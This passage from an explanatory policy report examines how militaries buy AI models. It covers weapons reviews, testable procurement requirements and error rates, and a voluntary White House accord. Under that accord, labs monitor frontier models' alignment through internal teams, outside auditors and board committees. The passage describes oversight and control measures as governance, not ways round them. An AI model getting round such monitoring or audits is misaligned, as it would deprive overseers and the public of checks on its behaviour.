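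Article 36 covers weapons and the means and methods of warfare, which leaves a gap similar to the one in Directive 3000.09. States can disagree about whether a chatbot that summarizes reports is any of these, and a government that classes it as office software may see no need for a review. A finding that a system can be used lawfully also does not establish how often it will go wrong in ordinary use, although a high enough error rate would affect whether its users can tell soldiers from civilians.

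### Procurement as a safety tool

Military buyers can demand better evidence from suppliers without waiting for a treaty or statute. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that militaries turn their principles into explicit, testable requirements before inviting bids, because adding them later is harder. The contract should then state what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures. They also want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols, so that companies could design for those figures from the start.

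Allenhöfer divides the requirements into two kinds. Compliance with the law of war, broken down into verifiable criteria, would be mandatory, and failure would disqualify a product from the competition. Qualities such as explainability, robustness and ease of auditing would earn points, so a company that had invested in them could beat a cheaper rival.

For the staff officer's tool, a mandatory criterion might require the model to flag a protected building in all 3,000 unseen cases in which the reports mention one. A weighted criterion might reward a product that links each entry on the target list to the reports behind it. Because the mandatory criterion sets a specific number, the buyer and seller can argue about it before the sale. The buyer must also decide how many omissions it will accept, which "any lawful use" language lets it avoid.

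Allenhöfer is lead counsel at a defense technology company, and firms that already employ lawyers and compliance staff would do well under weighted criteria. The proposal would still help buyers, but it assumes that they can tell a good safety feature from a well-written bid. Goussac and Boulanin note that this is difficult because few procurement officials have the technical knowledge, some AI systems are opaque, and companies treat the details as trade secrets. They insist that militaries keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. Without it, a military that requires a 0.1 percent error rate cannot check whether a vendor's system meets that requirement.

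The Pentagon's purchasing power also limits this method. It initially committed $1.9 million to OpenAI, which is unlikely to persuade the company to redesign a model it sells worldwide. An integrator such as Palantir earns far more from the military and has already changed Maven at its request. Requirements for source links, warnings and version records are therefore more likely to succeed with the company that builds the platform, but the underlying model still behaves as its developer trained it to. American procurement rules are another obstacle because they steer officials toward commercial products on the seller's usual terms.

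### The White House accord and outside auditors

The companies' own testing came under some outside scrutiny on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

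The two-page accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino. A company should monitor its frontier models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess it. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

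The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the companies then agreed with the government's AI task force:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
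| January 31, 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors that checks compliance |

The accord and its dates are voluntary. The companies are supposed to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

It is unclear whether the commitments cover military versions of models. Mascellino describes them as applying to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions military versions being exempted or expressly included. On a natural reading, a company that trains a special version for the Pentagon is still training a frontier model, so its internal controls and auditor should take that work into account.

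The commitment becomes hard to carry out once the model is delivered. A company cannot monitor a model on a closed government network if, like Anthropic with Claude Gov, it cannot see what staff ask. An auditor would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's permission. The Pentagon could also argue that the risk categories barely fit a customer who is entitled to plan attacks. Even an audit of the military version would examine whether the company's controls work, and a commander would learn little from it about the accuracy of a target list.

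Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force overseeing the accord, and Emil Michael is one of its vice chairs. Michael negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic's limits and now helps supervise the company's safety commitments. His knowledge of both sides could help the task force deal with military versions, but he also represents a customer that has asked for fewer restrictions.

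The independence of the government's civilian testers is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report in November that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such a request makes it harder for military and civilian buyers to treat the center's findings as a check on the government's preferences, though it does not prove that anyone altered a result.

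### Which way standards now flow

The models themselves still move mostly from civilian products into the military. Plummer calls the government a "taker," not a "maker," of frontier AI, in contrast to nuclear weapons, where its early monopoly let it shape both the technology and the rules. By the time the military receives a model, the developer has already chosen the training data, what the model should refuse to do, and the tests for dangerous capabilities. Some of the paperwork also comes from the civilian side. NSPM-11 told officials to keep the rules for AI in national security systems as consistent as appropriate with those for civilian agencies.

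Rules about control and access have begun to move from military to civilian use. Civilian procurement officials took up the "any lawful use" idea soon after the Pentagon did. This could affect civilian customers if a company finds it cheaper to build one product that satisfies the government than to maintain two. That is a reasonable expectation, but so far the visible evidence is in contract language rather than in the behavior of civilian models.

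National security officials are also gaining influence over how the government judges all frontier models. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 order from the Executive Office of the President, provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. In August the White House reviewed an evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it publicly. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, and critics warned that it could give some firms a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, wants that oversight in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned."

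There are good reasons to classify a benchmark that contains instructions for a cyberattack, and secrecy also prevents companies from training their models on the test questions. Secrecy is harder to justify for the test method, such as how many trials the testers ran and what they counted as a failure. A hospital or an allied army could use those details to judge a model for itself.

Accuracy requirements have influenced civilian products less than access requirements have. Allenhöfer expects that if several large buyers adopted similar standards, defense companies would build them into everything they sell, much as firms worldwide adapt to European Union rules to keep access to that market. This could work for companies that depend on defense sales. OpenAI and Google have enough other customers to do without those sales, so an army may get a more reliable model from them only if customers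 such as banks and hospitals also demand one.
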